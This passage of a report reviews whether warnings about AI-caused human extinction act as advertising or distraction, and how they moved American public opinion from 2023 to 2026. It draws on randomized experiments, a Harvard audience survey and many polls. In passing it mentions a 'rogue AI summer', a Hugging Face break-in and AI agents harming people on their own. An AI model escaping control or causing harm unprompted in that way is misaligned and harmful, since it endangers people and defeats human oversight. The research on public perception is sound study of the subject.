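Marketing is an unlikely motive for many of those who give warnings, because they have nothing to sell. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* also lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both quit OpenAI in 2024 over safety. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose equity worth millions of dollars.

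Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, makes the fullest case against the marketing theory, though he is not neutral, since he helped Kokotajlo write *AI 2027*. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The result makes it very hard to believe that the companies invented the fear, but it does not prove the researchers right. Hanna would say that they know how to build AI rather than how to judge its harms.

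Alexander also notes that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had those companies. Altman's remark about superhuman machine intelligence dates from 2015, when OpenAI had no product to sell.

Apocalyptic warnings would also be a strange way to sell anything. The economics blog Noahpinion imagines a door-to-door salesman who mentions a 2 to 25 percent chance that his microwaves will destroy the human race, and says the right response would be to show him out and call the FBI. The warnings do not seem to have attracted investors either. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell in the days around the September warnings. If fear attracted buyers, one would not expect Altman and Amodei to have softened their job forecasts just before their planned share sales.

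These replies rebut the idea that the warnings are a plot, and the evidence mostly suggests that the people giving the warnings are sincere. But Serazio and Lennard's argument does not require a plot, because a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. When Coxon wrote that AI would soon revolutionize every field, he promoted the companies more credibly than their own marketing could have, because he had resigned and plainly meant it.

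If the warnings work as advertising, people who hear them will probably come away believing that AI is more capable, whether or not they like it any better. Companies are also likely to warn most loudly when they need money or customers. If the distraction argument is right as well, listeners will probably become less concerned about fraud, bias or lost jobs, and politicians who take up the risk of extinction are likely to do less about those harms. A skeptical public might instead assume that the danger is sales talk and resent the companies anyway.

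### Why extinction may leave voters cold

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules against it, but they advise campaigners to talk about something else. Their advice deserves some weight because one would not expect it from people with their fears.

Few people were searching online for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 extinction statement, an open letter calling for a pause and an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search data is a crude measure, since people can worry about something without searching for it. In various polls, about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but they did not seem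 to be doing much about it.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with three psychological barriers. One, based on terror management theory, is that people avoid thinking about their own death. The theory, developed in the 1980s, holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. A person who hears "everyone dies" might therefore dismiss the message to stay calm.

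This barrier has the weakest support. In most of the experiments behind the theory, researchers remind people of their own death and then measure how they defend their beliefs, which is different from measuring how they respond to a forecast about AI. Many Labs 4, a joint project by many laboratories, also failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic experiments.

Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples also count against this claim. They praise *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, for changing opinion and policy, and they report that stories of teenagers' suicides drew an extraordinary response, though both subjects involve death. In a footnote they attribute the film's success to people's memories of Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may be right, but if so, AI extinction puts audiences off because it is unfamiliar, not because it is deadly. Lambert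 (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gave almost the opposite explanation for the spread of Coxon's posts, writing that "fear sells" because people cannot look away from it.

Another barrier is that people have a poor intuition for exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps multiplying by the same factor. The usual illustration is a chessboard with one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The last square alone needs more than nine quintillion grains, which almost nobody guesses. Psychologists have found this bias in experiments since the 1970s, and it affects highly educated people even when they know about it. It matters for AI because recursive self-improvement would also be exponential, so the danger could look distant until shortly before it arrived.

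The bias is therefore well supported, but it is less clear how much of the public's indifference it explains. It should make a scenario like *AI 2027*, which asks readers to follow the growth step by step, feel unrealistic. But Hubinger stated a probability and a deadline, which listeners can understand without any feel for exponential curves. They may instead doubt his figure because they do not see how a chatbot could kill them.

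The remaining barrier, a lack of personal reference points, is similar. Trippenbach and colleagues base it on the self-reference effect, which psychologists first described in 1977: people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. The finding is solid, but it is about memory, and Trippenbach and colleagues stretch it to cover whether people care about an issue or act on it. The stretch is plausible, since nearly everyone has had a job or a child but nobody has lived through an AI takeover. It also fits their message test for the Seismic Foundation, in which extinction came last of six themes.

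Trippenbach and colleagues were writing before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's posts. Fortune (2026) noted that people mostly reacted to AI with astonishment when Hinton quit Google in 2023, and that politicians had long been unable to talk safely about extinction. By September 2026, Sanders and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, were both discussing it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the odds of catastrophe had become "a gut-level question" for lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people. The barriers of 2023 may have weakened by 2026, though it is still easier to win attention than votes.

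### A system that people already think is rigged

Concerns about jobs and children may move people because they are familiar. Trippenbach and colleagues offer a further explanation, based partly on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People on lower incomes were more worried about AI than people in general. In focus groups, people talked about respect and being replaceable as well as pay. The researchers conclude that the public sees AI less as a separate problem than as part of a "complex" of changes that make life more pressured and less stable. People who already think the system works against them expect AI to work against them too.

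Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) applies a similar idea to American politics. The firm, which tests messages for Democrats, ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues in importance, though AI had risen more than any other issue in a year. Blue Rose argues that voters are asking "who is looking out for me" rather than whether AI is good or bad. In its December 2025 survey, 64 percent agreed that things in America are rigged for the elite, and 26 percent said they are mostly fair. Among Donald Trump's voters, 41 percent said rigged and 47 percent said mostly fair.

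The question about rigging did not mention AI, however, and Blue Rose asked its main questions about AI in later surveys. The firm's claim that voters see rigging and AI as one threat is its own interpretation. It came closest to testing this directly in March 2026, when it asked people to choose between two government priorities. Fifty-eight percent preferred helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits, and 20 percent preferred incentives that would help America outcompete other countries, even if companies profited while eliminating jobs.

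ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that favors rapid innovation, objects that this choice assumes a conflict between workers and companies, when higher productivity usually raises living standards. The objection has some force, because a question worded that way strongly favors one answer. Answers to other questions also suggest that wording mattered. While 56 percent were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, only 52 percent were concerned about losing one for any reason, and both cannot be literally true. ITIF nonetheless accepts that the economic insecurity is real.

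Blue Rose's populist message is also partly apocalyptic. The example advertisement it published opens by claiming that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, a forecast far more extreme than Amodei's that ITIF says has no credible basis. It then blames corporations and billionaires and promises a new job, health care and housing. Unlike a chief executive's warning, the advertisement identifies someone to blame and someone offering to help. Apocalyptic framing may fail with voters mainly when it includes neither.

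Industry critic Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told CNBC that treating public hostility as "a PR problem" would be "tremendously misguided". She argued that many people understand the future that the chief executives describe and do not want it. If she is right, Huang's hopeful messages would do little more to build support for AI than Amodei's warnings. Blue Rose's March survey gives her view some support, since only 36 percent trusted leaders who say that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone. But hostility can have more than one cause, and the warnings may still have made it worse.

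If extinction warnings don't matter much to voters, opinion of AI should have changed little after the most widely reported ones, and people who dislike AI should cite work, bills, children or billionaires as their reasons. Candidates should also have gained more from opposing a data center than from proposing a treaty on superintelligence. These predictions are unusually easy to check because more Americans heard that AI might kill them in September 2026 than ever before, and they voted eight weeks later.

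## What experiments show about hearing a warning

Polls from September 2026 cannot easily separate the effect of Coxon's posts from that of everything else that happened that summer. An experiment can do this better, because the researchers decide who hears a warning.

In a randomized experiment, researchers randomly choose which people read the text, so the groups start out alike on average, including in how much they already fear AI. Any later difference in their answers comes from the text or from luck, and statistics can estimate how large a difference luck could produce. In a before-and-after study, everyone gets the same text, and researchers compare each person's answers before and after. This design needs fewer people, but it has no comparison group to show what would have happened without the text. Some participants may also raise their second answer only because they have guessed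 what the researchers hope to find.

### The test of the distraction argument

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi ran three randomized online experiments with 10,800 people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific in samples balanced for ideology and gender. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

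Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with the opening text of its article. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone. The texts therefore resembled what a voter might read in a serious newspaper, though few voters read five in a row about the same danger.

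Participants gave their opinions in the same survey. In February, they rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. In June, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The table shows the change among people who read the extinction headlines. The last column gives the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values upwards because they tested dozens of hypotheses, some of which would look true by chance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

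| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
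| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, equivalent to roughly one reader in four moving up a point and the rest not moving. In February, the same headlines also made people think AI more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines distracted people from such harm.

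One result favors the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it, although June had no British participants. People were also more worried about present harms to begin with. In June they rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, even just after reading five headlines about the end of humanity. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

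These experiments test how warnings affect individuals' thinking. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, that leaves open whether talk of extinction affects which subjects get funding, expert attention and regulation. Bender and Hanna's complaints about Schumer's forums and Sanders's panel were mostly about those effects, so Hoes and Gilardi have answered only the part of the distraction argument that concerns individuals.

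They also asked about feelings toward AI and support for governing it, but their article reports effects only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it doesn't show whether the extinction headlines made anyone like AI less.

### Liking AI less and wanting more rules

In an American experiment published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, some participants read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Fifty-five percent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 percent of those who read no such sentence and 59 percent of those who read a hopeful one. The warning, which was about as long as the 2023 extinction statement, had little effect on support.

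A longer text had a much larger effect in a May 2024 experiment. Researchers gave about 3,000 Americans, matched to census figures, either a short definition of AI or the definition plus a mock news article of roughly 400 words. The article on AI's risks lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points. An equally long article on AI's benefits raised support for development by only 0.24 points and did not reduce demand for regulation. The warning therefore had the effects that each side of the dispute over such warnings predicts, making people like AI less and want more rules for it.

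That article, however, mostly covered immediate harms, such as errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write, rather than doom. The researchers also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. Perhaps partly for this reason, the control group ended up with 1,330 people and the other two with fewer than 900 each. Removing impatient people from only the article groups may have made the groups less alike.

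In another early experiment, conducted after ChatGPT's release when polls about AI risk were new, a master's student at Oxford compared fearful and hopeful messages about AI catastrophe. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either because malicious people misuse it or because it escapes control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope. Participants then answered questions in the same survey. The student wrote the articles for the experiment, which made them easier to compare, but voters had never seen them in the news.

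The fearful article raised readers' sense of the risk most, and the hopeful one raised it least. Nine percent of those who read the fearful article rated the existential risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The fearful article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal agency that would approve AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, and the differences between the three were too small to be reliable. If anything, the hopeful article increased support most. Its readers found it more credible and were more inclined to believe that regulation would work. More frightened people still wanted more regulation, but so did people who believed that something could be done. This is some evidence for Forlini's objection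 that posts like Coxon's alarm people without telling them what to do next.

The student called the work "highly imperfect" and admitted to testing too many things without firm hypotheses. The study used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts might explain the results. Still, the mixed article is the closest of the three to what voters hear from technology leaders, and its effect on perceived risk fell between those of the other two.

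A warning can also frighten people without describing a threat to everyone. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study Tabi Ward led as her honours thesis, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about a danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim, while others gave statistics about the size of the problem. Every story raised concern, but the ones with a victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The researchers drafted the stories with a 2023 version of ChatGPT and based most of them on news reports. Everyone read a story, so the comparison between the two kinds is more trustworthy than the overall rise in concern. Extinction is hard to present this way because it has no victims yet, though the most compelling story was an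 invented one about someone poisoned by a nerve agent that AI had designed.

### The audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, its co-author, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone's life. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event.

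Participants estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies carry on developing it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose more, from 50 to 70 percent, because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent and 60 to 80 percent, and the medians are the midpoints of those two ranges. The middle answer moved up by only one range, but that raised the median 20 points. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer as before.

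Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The two groups had started with similar estimates. The experts already knew the arguments, so the difference could mean that the arguments themselves persuaded newcomers. It could also mean that newcomers are quicker to defer to a confident speaker.

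There was no control group, and the second survey came straight after the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI is deadly may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously. Soares also had a stake in the result. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical voters. Before the talk, 93 percent of them already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll. Their starting estimate of 50 percent was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question that year.

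The format was also very different from news coverage. The audience spent an hour on the argument and could question the man making it, while someone who scrolls past Hubinger's estimate on a phone may spend a few seconds on it.

### Real news items

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about these dangers, used material that voters could have seen. Its first study, in December 2022, is now mainly of historical interest because ChatGPT was only weeks old at the time. Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in batches of 50. Each batch read one news article or watched one video about AI and extinction, and answered the same questions before and after. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had more effect than articles.

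Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause extinction, and counted a person as more aware if AI appeared on their list or moved up it. By this measure, 40 percent of participants became more aware. The scoring had no separate category for people who moved AI down the list, so it could not show a drop in awareness.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* tested seven items on 350 Americans in April 2023, showing each person one item. Readers of a *Time* essay in which Yudkowsky called for shutting AI development down changed their views most, raising their estimates of the chance of extinction by 11 percentage points on average. Estimates rose by about four points among people who saw either another *Time* essay or a Fox News article, which quoted a "godfather" of AI as saying that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity. People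 who trusted the outlet generally changed their estimates more, so the messenger may matter. Only 50 people saw each item, so the differences between items are rough.

The same surveys asked about a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American public opinion on AI moratorium*, the share who said that AI laboratories should pause rose from 24 to 39 percent, and the share who wanted the government to impose a pause if they did not rose from 22 to 35 percent. Fox News was again the exception, and support for a pause fell after exposure to it. In a later pilot study, Noah Wilson found that 56 percent of participants became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence.

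None of the Observatory's studies had a control group. They also recruited participants through Prolific. One reader of the results warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74 percent had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Hoes and Gilardi also used Prolific but balanced their sample for ideology. A skewed sample does less harm in a randomized experiment because the skew is the same in every group, but it can still mislead if conservatives respond differently to a warning.

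### Why the change may fade

These studies all measured beliefs within minutes of the warning, or about an hour at most. The Observatory noted that about half of such effects tended to persist in earlier research, but it did not check whether its own effects did.

There are good reasons to expect the effect to fade. Few people have a fixed estimate of the chance that AI will end the human race. When a survey asks for one, they base their answer on whatever comes to mind, and someone who has just read about extinction will be thinking about it. A week later they will be thinking about something else and may well give their old answer. Any participants who raised their estimates mainly to please the researchers had not formed a new belief that could last.

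Most of these participants also heard only one side. Kestin raised objections at Harvard, but in a typical experiment nobody dismisses the danger afterward, as Sankar did a week after Coxon's warning. Researchers have done little work on what happens when hopeful and fearful messages about AI compete, as they do in a campaign.

On the other hand, voters hear warnings repeatedly, and repetition might preserve an effect that would fade after one reading. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) offers suggestive data from several surveys of about 300 Americans. The surveys asked respondents to name three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024, 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent after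 the summer of 2026.

This is a series of surveys, not an experiment. The Observatory calls its method rough and does not think the 34 percent means much by itself, but it takes the upward trend seriously and suspects that faster AI progress and the "rogue AI summer" caused the latest rise. If so, people may have been responding to the Hugging Face break-in as much as to anything a chief executive said. The slow growth between April 2023 and April 2024 is also a problem for the view that warnings alone drive awareness, because the extinction statement came out in that period.

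### From a belief to a vote

None of these studies measures a vote. The Observatory came closest in April 2023, when it asked people how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 10, to vote in a hypothetical referendum on pausing AI. The average rose by 1.5 points among those who had watched a CNN interview or read Yudkowsky's essay, but by only 0.1 among those who had read the Fox News article. These figures measure intended turnout, not which way people would vote.

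A congressional election is harder to influence than a single-issue referendum because the candidates may agree about AI or never mention it. Someone in the Harvard audience could have gone from 50 to 70 percent and still voted for the same person in November. Hoes and Gilardi came a little closer to measuring behavior by asking some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI, but signing did not require anyone to give up a candidate they liked.

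To measure the effect on votes, researchers would have to randomly choose who hears a warning, then ask everyone in the study after the election how they voted. They would probably need many thousands of participants, because a warning that moves beliefs by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is unlikely to change more than a few votes in a hundred.

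## How public opinion of AI moved from 2023 to 2026, and how much the warnings explain

The experiments measured the effect of one warning within about an hour. Outside the laboratory, Americans heard many warnings over several years, amid other news, and only pollsters tracked their opinions throughout. Polls cannot isolate the effect of a warning, but they can show when opinion changed if the question's wording stays the same, since new wording can change the answers by itself.

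### The questions that pollsters repeated

Pew Research Center has the longest polling series on public opinion of AI. Since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38 percent were more concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). By the start of August 2023 the figure was 52 percent. After that it hardly moved, with 51 percent in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 again in June 2026. The 2021 figure, 37 percent, came from a slightly different question about "artificial intelligence computer programs", but leaving it out doesn't change the pattern.

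Nearly the whole rise took place in less than eight months. During those months, Hinton left Google and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement. That timing is roughly what Sacks and Huang would predict. But ChatGPT was also spreading then, and people were reading about cheating students, fake images and chatbots that made things up.

The figures by age in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) offer limited evidence about why concern rose. Between the two surveys, it rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, and slightly more among people over 50 than among people under 30. If using AI had caused the increase, concern should have risen most among the young, who use it most. The news therefore probably mattered more than experience, but extinction was only one of the AI stories in the news.

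Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share choosing "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in May 2026. Warnings continued while opinion improved. Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in late 2023, and Leike and Kokotajlo quit OpenAI over safety in 2024. If each new warning did lasting damage to AI's reputation, opinion should not have improved for two years.

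In Quinnipiac University's telephone polls, the share of people who thought AI would do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) to 55 percent in March 2026 (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI also rose, from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026).

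Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos did not ask whether AI is having a negative effect on society until March 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported their August and September results, which are in the table below with the others. Each row follows one question, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Pollster and answer | Late 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | March to August 2026 | September 2026 |
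|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) | |
| Gallup: more harm than good | | 40% | | 31% | 39% (May) | |
| Quinnipiac University: more harm than good in daily life | | | | 44% | 55% (March) | 53% |
| Rutgers University: angry about AI | | | 19% | | 30% (August) | |
| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times: negative effect on society | | | | | 36% (August) | 39% |

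Opinion of AI seems to have worsened twice, first in 2023 and again between 2025 and the spring of 2026. The second decline was well under way before the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the warnings of September. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, which finished on 3 March, found that 26 percent viewed AI favorably and 46 percent negatively (The Washington Times, 2026). Renbarger (2026), in *US Public Opinion Is Shifting Hard Against AI*, noted that AI polled lower than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

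Pew's steady total hides part of the second decline. Among adults under 30, the share more concerned than excited rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 55 percent in 2026, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 56 to 47 percent. Gallup also found a shift among adults under 30, with the share saying "more harm" rising from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Forecasts about entry-level jobs, and the actual difficulty of finding one, concern a 25-year-old more than a 60-year-old, which is not obviously true of warnings about extinction.

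### What wording does to the numbers

Blue Rose Research asked two similar questions in early 2026 and got very different answers. On AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", 18 percent of people were optimistic and 39 percent pessimistic. On "the future development" of AI, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. A newspaper could accurately cite Blue Rose to report either that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one or that the country is evenly split.

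Some of the difference probably comes from what each question asked about. "Development" suggests progress, and someone can be confident that AI will improve while fearing what it will do to society. The rest probably comes from the answers offered, since 29 percent said they were not sure on the first question and far fewer avoided taking a side on the second.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys to see how much question design matters. Many people take a middle answer when a pollster offers one. In Pew's latest survey, 37 percent did, and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned. When Quinnipiac asked about excitement and concern separately in March, 35 percent were at least somewhat excited and 80 percent were at least somewhat concerned, so evidently many were both.

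All five of Roser's surveys nonetheless found more negative views than positive ones, so the finding that opinion leans negative is reliable, even if the size of the gap isn't. Strong views were mostly negative. In an October 2026 Ipsos survey, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good".

Roser included only surveys with probability samples, which pollsters draw by dialing random phone numbers or writing to random addresses. He left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. Some members of these panels click through without reading, which inflates the numbers for rare and extreme answers. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample, the figure was 3 percent. This inflation matters for polls on extinction because headlines report the extreme answer.

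### September 2026 as a test

September 2026 was close to a natural experiment, in which events, rather than researchers, expose people to something at a known time. Coxon's posts, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay all came within five days. By 20 September, 69 percent of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. Some may have exaggerated, as people do when pollsters ask whether they follow the news, but many must have heard it.

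Opinion of AI barely moved. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55 percent in March. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose from 36 to 39 percent, the highest since the series began. But the September poll had a 3-point margin of error. If the August sample was about as large, two such polls would differ by 3 points or more at least one time in ten even if nobody had changed their mind.

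In the Pew and Gallup polls, only 9 percent of people view AI favorably, so its support had little further to fall. That doesn't explain the Quinnipiac results, where 34 percent expected more good than harm in March. Support there had plenty of room to fall, but the figure was still 34 percent in September.

The test has other weaknesses. Quinnipiac's two polls were six months apart. In between, Altman and Amodei softened their job forecasts in May, which may have reassured people, and then the Hugging Face break-in may have had the opposite effect, so the two could have canceled out. The Reuters/Ipsos polls were only about a month apart, but they do show a small rise. Polls of this size would miss a shift of two or three points, so the September warnings could have done a little damage that the polls didn't detect.

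Quinnipiac asks about daily life and Reuters/Ipsos about the effect AI is having now, so neither question covers the danger Coxon warned of. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails and has just read that its successors might kill everyone could sensibly give the same answers as before. The questions measure how much people like AI, so the result counts against Huang and Sacks, but it doesn't show whether people became more afraid of the future.

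Some evidence suggests that the warnings made people more worried about AI's risks. In the 18 to 21 September survey behind YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called those risks very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same run of warnings. The Existential Risk Observatory's figures for awareness have also risen. The simplest explanation is that the warnings made the danger more vivid but did little to change people's overall opinion of AI, which was already poor.

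### How many people believe in the danger

Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei's essay. Sixty-three percent said AI could destroy humanity one day, according to Politico's summary, quoted by Common Dreams. That figure combines the 17 percent who called destruction "almost certain", the 20 percent who saw a significant risk and the 26 percent who saw a moderate one (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

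That headline goes too far. The 63 percent includes people who answered "moderate," the mildest answer counted, which a person can choose without being very worried. Without them, the share falls to 37 percent. The 17 percent who said they were almost certain of destruction are a remarkable share if they meant it, but a few people in an online poll probably pick the most dramatic answer whatever they believe.

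In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". People can be concerned without thinking this is likely, since even a one in a hundred chance is a reasonable cause for concern. In the same poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own, which is mainly what Coxon and Hubinger were talking about.

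In a June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters for *The Argument*, a political magazine, 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). Only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Most people who expected extinction were apparently going to vote on other issues, so they may not have expected it very firmly.

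The belief was common well before September. Renbarger's review of 13 polls includes a YouGov survey from December 2025 in which 77 percent were concerned that AI could be a risk to humanity and 39 percent were very concerned. Quinnipiac's figures nine months later, after the most publicized warnings to date, were 73 and 38 percent. The questions and methods differ, so the comparison does not prove that concern stayed level, but it shows no clear surge. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI, had also found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause humanity significant harm without proper safeguards.

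YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 percent. Both groups lived through the same warnings, so the warnings alone cannot explain why only liberals changed. The obvious difference is their view of Trump, who took office in 2025, backs fast development and has dismissed the fears. That gave his supporters, but not his opponents, a reason to discount the warnings.

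Still, the gap between the parties is smaller than on most subjects. In Politico's poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 60 percent of Trump's voters. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported that 17 percent of each group thought destruction almost certain. The main difference was that 26 percent of Harris's voters chose "significant" risk, compared with 17 percent of Trump's.

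The fear is also common outside the United States. Public First surveyed more than two thousand people in each of the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Between 55 and 65 percent in each country saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An average of 12 percent across the six countries thought destruction almost certain, the most extreme answer, which Americans were somewhat more likely than others to give.

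### What people want done about the pace

Politico also asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it. Forty-eight percent agreed that AI is already "good enough" and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted development to continue because of the benefits. Trump's voters favored a pause by 44 to 40 percent, and Harris's by 58 to 28.

Quinnipiac offered four options instead of two. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. With slowing down as an option, support for stopping was well below Politico's 48 percent. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise concluded from its September poll that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Amodei had asked for nearly the same thing a few days earlier. He may have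 given people the idea or asked for something most of them already wanted.

Earlier polls support the second explanation. A Fox News poll in January found that 59 percent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent, and in May YouGov (2026) put it at 71. The Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, asked again in the autumn and found 64 percent, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

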